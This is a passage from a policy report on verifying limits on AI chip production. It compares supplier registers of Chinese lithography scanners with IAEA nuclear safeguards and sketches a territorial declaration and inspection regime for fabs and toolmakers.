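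A tool that used a different process could fall outside the presumption, as Brazil's centrifuges would have fallen outside one based on the jet nozzle. ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have studied using a particle accelerator instead, and a scanner with that light source might not count as a copy even if the rest of it closely resembled ASML's.

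Without a presumption of copying, inspectors would have to prove it from the machine and its history. If the builders had taken parts from an old foreign scanner, serial numbers on the lenses, wafer stages and lasers would be the clearest evidence. Inspectors could also compare the control software with the supplier's, check purchase records and interview the supplier's former engineers. Some of this would require opening the machine and comparing it with the supplier's confidential drawings, which neither the builder nor the supplier would welcome. Inspectors would also first have to know that the machine existed, which they could not learn from a sales register.

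### How far China's own scanners have come

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, has dry scanners in series production. These work without the layer of water and print coarser patterns. *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes the new generation that SMEE showed in November 2026. SMEE says that Chinese logic and memory fabs already use its equipment, that its scanners have processed more than 10 million wafers, and that it controls the supply of key components, including the optics.

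These are the company's own claims, and the wafer total is less impressive than it sounds, because a single scanner handling 200 wafers an hour around the clock would reach 10 million in under six years. In July 2026, an anonymous industry expert told The Insider (*Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*) that the best scanner SMEE had produced in series was for 90-nanometre chips, and that it was rumoured to work so badly that Chinese chipmakers kept buying from ASML. Still, advanced chips have coarse layers too, so even mediocre dry scanners could take over part of the work on a production line and lower its foreign share.

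Chinese immersion scanners have reached trial use. In July 2026 a person familiar with the project told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company, had begun mass production. The Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, gave figures of about five machines for 2026 and twenty for 2027. The source expected the scanners to need more testing and said they were far from matching ASML's. Two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five scanners and that the 28-nanometre programme had moved to validation in fabs.

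Aishengna has published nothing about its work and has no website, so the evidence comes from anonymous sources and company registers. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out in the Reuters story that making a handful of scanners is different from making scanners that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafer runs. Public reports up to early December 2026 do not show a fab selling chips made on Aishengna's machines.

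If the five domestic scanners are all in Chinese fabs, they make up about 1.4 percent of the immersion scanners there, using the CTS figure for the number of foreign ones. If twenty more are added in 2027 and there are no further imports, the share would be about 7 percent. The domestic share of all chipmaking equipment is much higher because firms such as Naura and AMEC already sell etching and deposition tools in volume, so it is a poor guide to when a fab could do without foreign scanners.

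China's EUV machine is still at the prototype stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year that filled nearly a whole factory floor. According to Jacobs's account of the report in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of them bought at auctions in China. A register that recorded only the first buyer would not have shown where those parts went.

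Later news gives more evidence of China's effort than of its results. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was working on its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by Tsinghua alumni, showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair without switching it on. It claims more than 15 watts of output and 90 percent domestic components, but Tom's Hardware suspects in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* that it measured the power at the plasma, before the optics that collect the light. ASML measures after those optics, where the sources in its early NXE:3400 machines delivered 125 to 150 watts. The start-up expects to bring its source to market in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap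 with ASML remains wide*, also judges that China remains well behind.

Forecasts for the scanners in between differ widely, so a treaty should not depend on a fixed date for the end of China's reliance on foreign scanners. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) puts the first viable domestic scanner capable of 7-nanometre chips at 2038, ten years after Beijing's target for working chips from its EUV machine. The analysts in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) see no danger to ASML's dominance unless the United States steps in.

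### The case for staying with suppliers

Inspectors who work from suppliers' records need less cooperation from the inspected state. The Dutch and Japanese governments could give them access to ASML's and Nikon's order books without asking Beijing. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that if export controls keep AI hardware concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments have to take part in verification. Visits to Chinese fabs would still require China's consent, but inspectors would already know how many scanners to expect.

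Suppliers may also remain important after China can build whole machines. Most of its scanners will be foreign for years, and they need maintenance. Without ASML's servicing, yields in Chinese fabs would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), although the article gives no basis for that range. Domestic scanners also need foreign supplies. James reports that Chinese firms have less than 1 percent of the market for immersion resist, the light-sensitive coating that immersion scanners expose. Most immersion resist comes from a few Japanese companies.

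Photoresist could be especially useful to inspectors, because a fab uses some for every exposure and can store it for only months. Deliveries would give a running estimate of how much immersion lithography a country was doing, regardless of who built the scanners. If a fab with ten declared scanners bought enough resist for fifteen, inspectors could ask where the rest was going. The estimate would not distinguish AI chips from memory or phone chips, and it would lose its value once Chinese firms made good resist themselves.

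All of this evidence depends on suppliers continuing to do business in China, and current US policy may work against that. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington expanded the foreign direct product rule on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Senate version would also end servicing of immersion scanners already in China, @lithos_graphein reports.

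Banning servicing as a sanction would deprive governments of important evidence for verification, because engineers' visits, orders for spare parts and software updates all help a supplier know which machines are running and where. According to IO+, critics also warn that Chinese chipmakers might take apart and copy the scanners they have.

The supplier states would have to agree too. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in December 2026, when it was still a proposal. His foreign minister had insisted a week earlier that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. China can also apply pressure through decrees it adopted in 2026, which threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies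 that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A treaty that China had signed could remove this conflict between foreign and Chinese rules for ASML, which unilateral controls cannot do.

ASML's business in China is already shrinking. China accounted for 41 percent of its system sales in 2024, 33 percent in 2025 and only 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Fewer new sales mean fewer new licences, and so fewer chances to attach conditions that the buyer will accept.

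Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and recommends starting AI verification with a limited system whose powers can expand. A supplier-based register would fit that advice and would be easier to draw up now than later. In late 2026 it could include almost every immersion scanner in China, because nearly all of them came from ASML. If governments waited until Chinese firms had delivered a few hundred of their own, the register would start out missing a large share of China's scanners.

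## Comprehensive safeguards: accounting for all nuclear material in a state

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear safeguards no longer depend on suppliers. Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether it bought the material or mined it domestically.

### From supply to presence

Article III.1, which the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) reproduces in full, applies safeguards to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium. The duty covers activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere, which would include a laboratory it ran abroad.

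*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for each state's agreement with the agency. Its first two paragraphs repeat the duty in Article III and give the agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all the material. Paragraph 41 calls for a single inventory of the nuclear material in the whole state, "irrespective of its origin". If India had joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, its home-built reactors at Kalpakkam would have come under safeguards just like the Canadian-designed ones at Rajasthan, because both burn uranium on Indian soil.

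In other respects the new system is narrower than the old one. Inspectors visit a plant because it holds nuclear material or soon will, not because the plant itself is on a list. They check only that nobody diverts the material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, whereas an item-specific agreement rules out any military purpose. Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the agency how much material it has withdrawn, but the agency has no say over the military activity. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, no state had yet made such an arrangement.

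Article III.4 of the NPT gives a state 18 months from ratification to conclude its safeguards agreement (IAEA, 2002). South Yemen joined the treaty in June 1979 and still had no agreement ten years later, though the IAEA knew of no relevant nuclear activity there. Safeguards also remain a condition of nuclear trade. Under Article III.2, parties may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards.

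### From the first report to routine inspection

Paragraph 7 requires the state to set up a national system that accounts for all its nuclear material. The agency checks that system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Under paragraph 62, the state must send an initial report on all its material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. Iran's agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, so its report was due by 30 June.

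Meanwhile, the state and the agency negotiate the subsidiary arrangements, a technical annex that they should try to bring into force within 90 days. During these talks, the state provides design information on its existing plants. Under paragraph 43, this covers each plant's location, purpose and capacity, the layout of its important equipment, how material moves through it and how the operator keeps accounts. For a new plant, the state must provide this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters. Because the deadline depended on when material arrived, a state could spend years building a plant before it had to tell the inspectors.

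Inspectors then verify the initial report. Under paragraphs 71 and 76, they may go, with a week's notice, to any location where the report or an inspection connected with it indicates that there is nuclear material. This work establishes the opening inventory, which every later check depends on. If the state left out some material and the inspectors did not notice, the accounts can balance from then on and still be incomplete.

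The agency next uses the design information to divide each plant into material balance areas. Paragraph 110 defines these as areas where everything that enters or leaves can be measured and the stock can be counted when necessary. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), a set of lecture slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows an enrichment plant with two such areas. One stores cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, and the other contains the enrichment process, including the centrifuge halls.

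Within these areas the agency picks strategic points, such as a scale, a sampling tap or the door of a store, where inspectors can get the information they need. Once the subsidiary arrangements list these points, paragraph 76(c) confines routine inspections to them and to the plant's records. Inspectors therefore have wider access while checking the first inventory than in later years.

From then on, the operator records every movement of material, and the state reports the changes within 30 days of the end of each month. From time to time the operator counts and measures everything in the area, and the state reports the resulting balance within 30 days of the count (paragraph 63). Inspectors compare the reports with the records, measure material themselves, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits. Boyer describes one full stock-taking a year at an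 enrichment plant, with up to eleven monthly visits in between.

In its technical conclusion under paragraph 30, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for in each balance area over the period and how accurate that figure is.

### Balancing the books

The calculation is simple:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The first three terms give the stock expected from the records, and the last is the stock the operator actually counts. In a reactor, the plutonium that forms counts as an increase, and the uranium that the chain reaction consumes counts as a decrease.

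The difference is rarely zero, even at an honest plant, because no measurement is exact. Suppose a plant handles plutonium and measures each of the four totals with a standard error of 0.5 percent. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and a year's balance might look like this:

| | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 | 0.60 |
| Receipts | 800 | 4.00 |
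| Shipments | 780 | 3.90 |
| Closing stock | 137 | 0.69 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **3** | **5.66** |

The missing 3 kilograms are about half a standard error, so they are no evidence of theft. But if inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty at a plant where nothing was stolen, they have to ignore any gap below 9.3 kilograms. If someone removed 8 kilograms, enough for a bomb, inspectors would detect the loss about 41 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to be nearly 19 kilograms.

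More frequent balances make a sudden removal easier to detect. A monthly balance covers a twelfth of the annual throughput and about the same stocks, so its standard error falls to just under 1 kilogram, and a loss of 8 kilograms would be obvious. A thief could still take two-thirds of a kilogram a month and reach 8 kilograms in a year without causing a large gap in any single balance. Inspectors can add up the monthly figures, but this also adds up any consistent error, such as one from a badly calibrated scale. This is one reason why paragraph 29 calls for seals and surveillance alongside the accounts.

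Actual errors depend on the instrument. Boyer reports that inspectors can weigh a full cylinder of uranium hexafluoride to within 1 to 5 kilograms. Portable instruments measure its enrichment with an uncertainty of 5 to 25 percent, and laboratory analysis reduces this to 0.1 to 0.5 percent. A cylinder holding two tonnes of the compound at 4 percent enrichment contains about 54 kilograms of uranium-235, so a 5 percent error amounts to 2.7 kilograms and a 0.5 percent error to 0.27 kilograms. Inspectors can use portable instruments to find cylinders that are empty or badly mislabelled, and send samples to the laboratory to find small errors that would add up over many cylinders.

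### How much, and how soon

Paragraph 28 sets the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. It gives no figures for either term; the agency set them later. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goal is the time within which inspectors should detect the diversion of that amount.

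| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| The same uranium after use in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

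The quantities for uranium refer only to its uranium-235 content. About 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, while nearly two tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent contain 75 kilograms.

The goals follow from estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready. The agency estimates one to three weeks for pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds. A state that took such material the day after a monthly visit might finish the parts before the next visit. Other governments would get early warning only if the state worked more slowly than the agency assumes, or if a camera or seal revealed the removal sooner.

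The goal for low-enriched uranium is looser still. Boyer models a hidden plant of 2,900 centrifuges that runs on stolen uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. In 140 days, it would turn about 1,900 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, less than one standard cylinder holds, into weapons-grade uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The stolen feed would contain only about 45 kilograms of uranium-235, so a state could take enough for a bomb without reaching the 75-kilogram mark, and finish well within the year. Inspectors who visit monthly and count cylinders would probably notice a missing one, but the formal goal is adequate only if the state has no hidden plant to enrich the material.

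### The limits states obtained

Countries with large civil nuclear industries had reasons to limit inspectors' access. During the treaty talks in 1967, Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear-weapon states opposed a rule that imposed safeguards only on non-nuclear-weapon states, according to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, an introduction to the American safeguards agreement by the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Their companies would have to admit foreign inspectors, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would not. The rule stayed, but INFCIRC/153 contains many protections for the affected industries.

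One protection is a ceiling on inspection effort. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms, the weighted unit that the older agreements also use, gets at most one routine inspection a year. Paragraph 80 allows the agency a sixth of a man-year for each larger reactor, which is 50 inspector-days of up to eight hours. The agency can pool these days, so in a country with twelve such reactors, inspectors have 600 days and may spend more of them at some sites than at others. The state can ask for consultations if it thinks they are concentrating unduly on one plant. For plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the ceiling rises with the amount of material and is never below 450 inspector-days.

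The older rules gave inspectors access to the largest reactors at any time, so in this respect states accepted safeguards on more plants in exchange for less inspection at the large ones. Paragraph 84 partly makes up for this by letting the agency make some routine inspections at random and without notice. Otherwise it must give 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice at the rest.

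States also obtained a late starting point for safeguards, since paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing. The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Before that stage, the state reports only exports and imports. Inspectors therefore do not routinely compare what a country's mines produce with what its conversion plants receive. A government could set aside some domestic yellowcake for a secret plant before it entered the accounts, and the material would not show up as missing.

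Several paragraphs protect information. The agency may ask only for the minimum it needs (paragraph 8), and must examine particularly sensitive designs on the state's premises if the state asks. It must keep commercial secrets confidential (paragraph 5). If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the state can have a special balance area drawn around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself. A state may also reject individual inspectors and send escorts with those it accepts, as long as the escorts do not delay them.

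In some countries the agency shared the work or did very little of it. By 1989 ten members of the European Community had a joint agreement under which their regional inspectorate, Euratom, collected the accounts and carried out its own inspections. The agency was to rely on observing Euratom's inspections wherever that was enough. For states that had no significant nuclear material, a protocol suspended most of the detailed procedures. This saved effort, but the agency relied largely on each state's word that it qualified.

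### Opening the centrifuge halls

Secrecy caused the most trouble at centrifuge plants. Centrifuge designs are valuable to commercial rivals and to anyone who wants to make a bomb. But inspectors who stay outside the centrifuge hall cannot see whether the operator has rearranged the pipes to produce highly enriched uranium. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors tried to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were turned away. In his view, work outside the hall could not rule out diversion or higher enrichment.

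In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) uses American, British and German government documents to show that disagreements over access delayed a model approach for more than a decade. Six holders of the technology set up the Hexapartite project with the IAEA and Euratom in November 1980. They were the United States, Japan, Australia and the three partners in the Almelo plant (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands). The three partners had trouble agreeing even among themselves, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would settle the terms for Almelo without them.

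The project ended in February 1983 with a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, describes it as the participants' preferred solution for commercial plants in NPT states. Inspectors do most of their measuring outside the hall, where they weigh and sample the cylinders that go in and out. They also ask to enter the hall without advance notice. Boyer puts this at four to twelve visits a year for plants below a certain capacity, and the operator must let the inspectors in within two hours. The delay may be long enough to cover a sensitive component, but it leaves little time to undo changes to the pipework.

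Inside, inspectors compare the hall with the design information, following procedures negotiated in advance to protect the operator's secrets. They also use a gamma-ray test on the gas in the pipes. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* describes this as a "go/no-go" measurement, because it only has to show whether the enrichment is below 20 percent. This lets inspectors check for enrichment levels that matter for a bomb without learning how well the centrifuges perform.

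The project's members concluded that the approach was effective, but several had their own plants to protect. Walker, whose judgement is more independent, argues that the three-country partnership complicated the talks but, combined with limited access, probably did more for non-proliferation than a deal the Dutch might have made alone.

Both the accounts and the gamma test can miss undeclared feed. Between visits, an operator could run undeclared natural uranium through the declared centrifuges and remove the product at the usual 4 percent enrichment. The books would still balance because the extra uranium was never in them, and the gas would pass the test. A small secret plant could then enrich the product further, and would need much less enrichment work than if it started with natural uranium. In 2014, Boyer still described undeclared feed as a gap that inspectors wanted to close.

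### Why inspectors mostly checked declared plants

The agency's duty, as worded, extends to hidden material. Paragraph 2 refers to all material in peaceful activities, and paragraph 19 allows the Board to act if the agency cannot verify that no material "required to be safeguarded" has been diverted. Both provisions apply even to material that a state leaves out of its report. The agency therefore had a legal basis for checking whether a declaration was complete as well as correct.

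But the routine procedures all start from what the state has declared. Inspectors verify the initial report, visit the strategic points of known plants and calculate a balance for each known area. A secret plant is outside these areas, so the accounts would not show its material as missing. Baker finds that the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, most notably in Iraq, although he adds that the weapons programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

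Baker attributes the design of nuclear verification to pressures on negotiators. Governments wanted effective checks, but also to protect secrets, limit costs and disruption, keep their industries competitive and preserve their sovereignty. He infers this from reports on negotiations, their outcomes and the account of Rose Gottemoeller, and he concedes that these sources omit many details. Gottemoeller was a chief US negotiator of the New START treaty with Russia, almost forty years after the talks on INFCIRC/153, so her experience is weak evidence about those talks.

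The text of INFCIRC/153 is better evidence. Its inspection ceilings, rules on secrets and duty to avoid hampering economic development show that these pressures affected the result. The pressures account well for the limited access to declared plants. They would also have made a search for secret plants unpopular, because inspectors would have had to enter places that the state called irrelevant. But the restrictive text does not show that negotiators considered such searches and rejected them.

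The countries that caused most concern around 1970 included industrial states such as West Germany and Japan, which had or would soon have large declared stocks of nuclear material. For them, taking material from a civil plant might have looked easier than building a second fuel cycle in secret. This could also explain the emphasis on diversion in paragraph 28, though it does not prove what the drafters had in mind.

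Secret enrichment plants may also have seemed too large to hide. Most enrichment plants at the time used gaseous diffusion and needed enormous amounts of power. Governments may have expected their own satellites and spies to find plants that large, and Baker notes that the agency still relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence services. Expecting to find secret plants this way would have been reasonable in 1971, but much less so once centrifuges spread. According to Boyer, a centrifuge plant needs about a fiftieth of the electricity of a diffusion plant, takes up less space and gives off less waste heat. Only the negotiating records could show how much this expectation influenced the negotiations.

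### Special inspections

INFCIRC/153 includes a procedure for inspecting beyond the declared sites. Under paragraph 73(b), the agency may make a special inspection if it considers the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, inadequate for it to fulfil its responsibilities. A special inspection can involve extra days at a known plant or access to a location the state has not declared. The agency can also use one to check a special report, which a state must send if it thinks it may have lost material.

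Paragraph 77 requires the agency to consult the state at once and to obtain additional access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board of Governors or to an arbitral tribunal. In an urgent case, the Board can demand action without delay under paragraph 18, even during a dispute. If the state still refuses and the Board finds that the agency cannot verify the absence of diversion, the Board can report the matter to the Security Council, and the state cannot take that finding to arbitration.

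This is a considerable legal power, but it is hard to use. Inspectors need a reason to doubt the state's account and some idea of where to look, and routine visits to strategic points rarely provide either. The consultations also reveal the agency's suspicions to the state, which gives it time to clear a site. Because the procedure is an exception, a request looks like an accusation. The Director General therefore has to consider whether the Board will support him if the state refuses, as North Korea did in 1993.

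## Declaring and inspecting every fab and toolmaker in a state

Comprehensive safeguards cover nuclear material wherever it came from. The equivalent for AI chips would be territorial verification, in which a state declares every relevant tool, fab and toolmaker on its territory and inspectors check the declaration. This would apply regardless of who built them, so a Chinese scanner would have the same status as a Dutch one. No state has agreed to such a system. Researchers have proposed many of its parts, but a model text and worked numbers can only illustrate how they might fit together.

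### What to count

Nuclear safeguards rest on accounting for a few materials. Chip inspectors would have several things they could count, and each count would leave something out:

| Object | What a count shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Scanners** | An upper limit on how many wafers a fab can expose | Which chips the fab makes, and how many of them work |
| **Other chipmaking tools** | Whether a production line is complete | Little about AI, since the same tools make ordinary chips |
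| **Wafers** | Production while it is under way | The number of working dies on each wafer |
| **Finished AI chips** | The thing the treaty limits | Dies that left the fab before packaging |
| **High-bandwidth memory** | Roughly how many AI processors a packaging plant could complete | Memory that goes into other products |

Scanners are the best place to start because a country has at most a few hundred advanced ones, each weighs many tonnes, and every wafer has to pass through them repeatedly. Inspectors can then count wafers and finished chips to work out how much of the scanners' capacity a fab used. Memory provides a separate check on the number of processors. Suppose each AI processor needs six memory stacks, memory fabs have delivered 6.6 million stacks, and packaging plants declare 1 million processors. The remaining 600,000 stacks would be enough for another 100,000 processors, so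 inspectors would ask to see them, whether stored or scrapped.

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty to stop states from building AI that greatly exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It defines chipmaking equipment broadly, including lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and packaging tools. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts chip tracking first and adds equipment tracking as a treaty's limits become stricter.

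### Where in the supply chain to begin

Nuclear safeguards start only after mining and ore processing, which leaves a gap. Chip inspectors could avoid a similar gap by starting with raw silicon, but nearly all of it goes into ordinary chips and solar panels. Scher and Thiergart rate tracking raw materials and parts as only moderately feasible and doubt that the materials are specific enough to AI. Starting with finished processors would be too late, because someone could take unpackaged dies out of the fab before the first count.

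The MIRI draft covers chips from the fabrication of processors and their memory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Under such a rule, inspectors could start accounting for wafers when blank ones arrive at the fab in numbered lots.

The duty to declare a machine should begin before the machine is complete. Otherwise, a toolmaker could keep ten scanners undeclared by leaving each one lens short. The duty could begin when the firm finishes any critical module, such as the projection optics, the light source or the stage that moves the wafer. A state should also declare a new fab when it decides to build one, rather than only before nuclear material arrives, as the original nuclear rules required for nuclear facilities.

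### Which older fabs to exempt

Most chip production has nothing to do with AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an estimate by Belfield and colleagues that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1 percent of chips made with processes below 7 nanometres, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A treaty that fully inspected even the makers of washing-machine controllers would waste most of its effort on chips unrelated to AI.

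An exemption based on what a fab says it makes would be easy to abuse. A fab for car chips may have immersion scanners that could also make AI chips, so the exemption should depend on the fab's tools. A fab with only dry scanners could be listed on the register, and inspectors could visit occasionally to confirm that no more advanced scanners have arrived. At a car-chip fab with immersion scanners, inspectors could count the scanners regularly without fully accounting for the wafers. Full wafer accounting would apply to fabs that make AI chips or have a complete line that could make them.

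The MIRI draft sets the threshold for "advanced" chips at the 28-nanometre generation and restricts their export to states outside the treaty. Its monitoring covers only plants that make or could make AI chips, rather than all advanced chip production. The annex that would define those plants is still unwritten, and negotiators would probably spend much of their time on it.

Small research lines can together produce many chips. A laboratory that finishes 10 wafers a month, with 60 dies each and half of them working, makes 3,600 working dies a year. Twenty such laboratories make 72,000. Any exemption for research therefore needs a national ceiling, like the one-kilogram total for plutonium and enriched uranium under item-specific safeguards.

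### Who reports

The state would be responsible for the declaration, as it is under comprehensive safeguards, and would collect the data from companies, including foreign ones. If a South Korean firm owns a memory fab in China, China would declare it, because each state would be responsible for the facilities on its territory.

Foreign suppliers should keep reporting too. If the Netherlands reports the export of a scanner and China does not report its arrival, inspectors know which machine to ask about. Belfield thinks a basic registry of advanced AI chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of the six is a Chinese chipmaker, so a territorial register would need reports from many more companies.

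Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement that also involves the United States.

A treaty would also have to cover the states that sponsor it, or it would revive the complaint that the NPT let companies in the nuclear-weapon states escape inspection. The MIRI draft puts the United States and China under the same production rules as everyone else, although it gives both a veto over the inspectorate's decisions.

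### A model undertaking

A basic undertaking based on the opening paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 might read:

> The State accepts verification of all relevant chipmaking tools, all makers of such tools, and all plants able to make AI chips or their memory, on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whoever built or supplied them. The sole purpose is to verify that nobody makes AI chips outside the limits of this treaty or removes them from the register. The inspectorate has the right and the duty to ensure that verification covers everything the State should declare, including anything it has left out. The inspectorate shall ask only for the information it needs and keep that information confidential.

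The phrase "whoever built or supplied them" means that coverage does not depend on foreign sales. The words "including anything it has left out" state the duty to check completeness, which INFCIRC/153 only implied. The text has no counterpart to the clause that lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for submarine fuel. A similar exception for military AI chips would do far more damage, because the same processors can train both civilian and military models.

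The initial declaration would contain:

- every scanner, with its maker, model, serial number, owner, location and condition, including machines in storage or in pieces;
- the other main tools in each covered fab, with their capacity in wafers a month;
- the site and floor plan of each covered fab and packaging plant, its processes and products, and any extension under construction;
- every plant that makes scanners or their critical modules, with past output, unfinished machines and spare modules;
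- wafers in production, and stocks of dies, memory stacks, finished AI chips and rejects;
- the size of each AI chip design and the number of dies per wafer;
- retired and resold tools, with the buyers of their parts.

The last item matters because old machines have already supplied parts for China's EUV prototype. As with nuclear material, later counts against the register would not detect anything missing from the opening inventory, such as ten hidden scanners.

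Under INFCIRC/153, a state has about a month to send its first report. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for a register of AI chip clusters, with updates at least every 90 days. A state could list a few hundred scanners faster than that, but would probably need the 120 days for wafers and smaller tools. Quarterly updates would be too slow to track scanners, since a machine could leave one fab and start work elsewhere before the next update. The draft's rule for moving AI chips, which requires 14 days' notice and a chance for inspectors to watch, would suit scanners better.

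### A significant quantity for tools

For tools, the equivalent of the nuclear significant quantity might be enough capacity to make a dangerous number of chips within a set time. Baker assumes in his cost estimates that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and this range can be used here in place of an agreed figure.

One scanner's capacity follows from a simple calculation:

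*Good dies per month = wafers per hour × hours in the month × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield*

Uptime is the share of time the machine is working, and yield is the share of dies that work. The table applies the formula to an advanced scanner and a weak home-built one over a 30-day month, using assumed values for every input.

| | Advanced scanner | Weak home-built scanner |
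|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 150 | 10 |
| Uptime | 80% | 40% |
| Exposures per wafer | 20 | 20 |
| Finished wafers per month | 4,320 | 144 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 60 |
| Yield | 50% | 20% |
| **Good dies per month** | **about 130,000** | **about 1,700** |
| Time to make 10,000 good dies | 2.3 days | 5.8 months |
| Time to make 100,000 good dies | 23 days | 4.8 years |

One advanced scanner has the chip capacity of 75 weak machines. If the treaty set the significant quantity at capacity for 100,000 chips a year, one advanced scanner would far exceed it, while reaching it would take five weak machines. Inspectors could therefore treat each advanced scanner as a significant quantity and weak machines as significant only in groups.

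These ratings would soon be out of date. If engineers improved the weak machine to 50 wafers an hour, 60 percent uptime and 40 percent yield, it would make about 26,000 good dies a month, fifteen times as many as before. The number of chips considered dangerous would also change. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts the inspection rules for chemical weapons, which date from 1997 and still largely work, with AI capabilities, which change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Inspectors would need the authority to re-rate machines every year without renegotiating the treaty.

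How often inspectors should visit depends on how a state might cheat. A state that moved a scanner to a hidden line would have to install and adjust it, start new wafers and wait about three months for the first finished ones. A monthly count of scanners should reveal that one is missing before then. Cheating inside a declared fab is much faster, because the machines are already running and thousands of wafers are partly finished. One advanced scanner supports about 30,000 good dies a week, so even weekly visits would leave time to make 10,000 unreported chips. Instruments in declared fabs would therefore have to record production continuously.

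The formula gives an upper limit, since other tools may be the bottleneck. If a line's etching machines can process only 1,000 wafers a month, the scanner will be idle most of the time and the line will make 30,000 good dies instead of 130,000. A shortage of memory or packaging could further reduce the number of finished processors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest using a fab's floor area and its number of lithography machines to bound its output. Inspectors could calculate a limit from each kind of tool and use the lowest, provided they had checked that the state was not hiding more of the scarce tool.

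### Why output accounts are not enough

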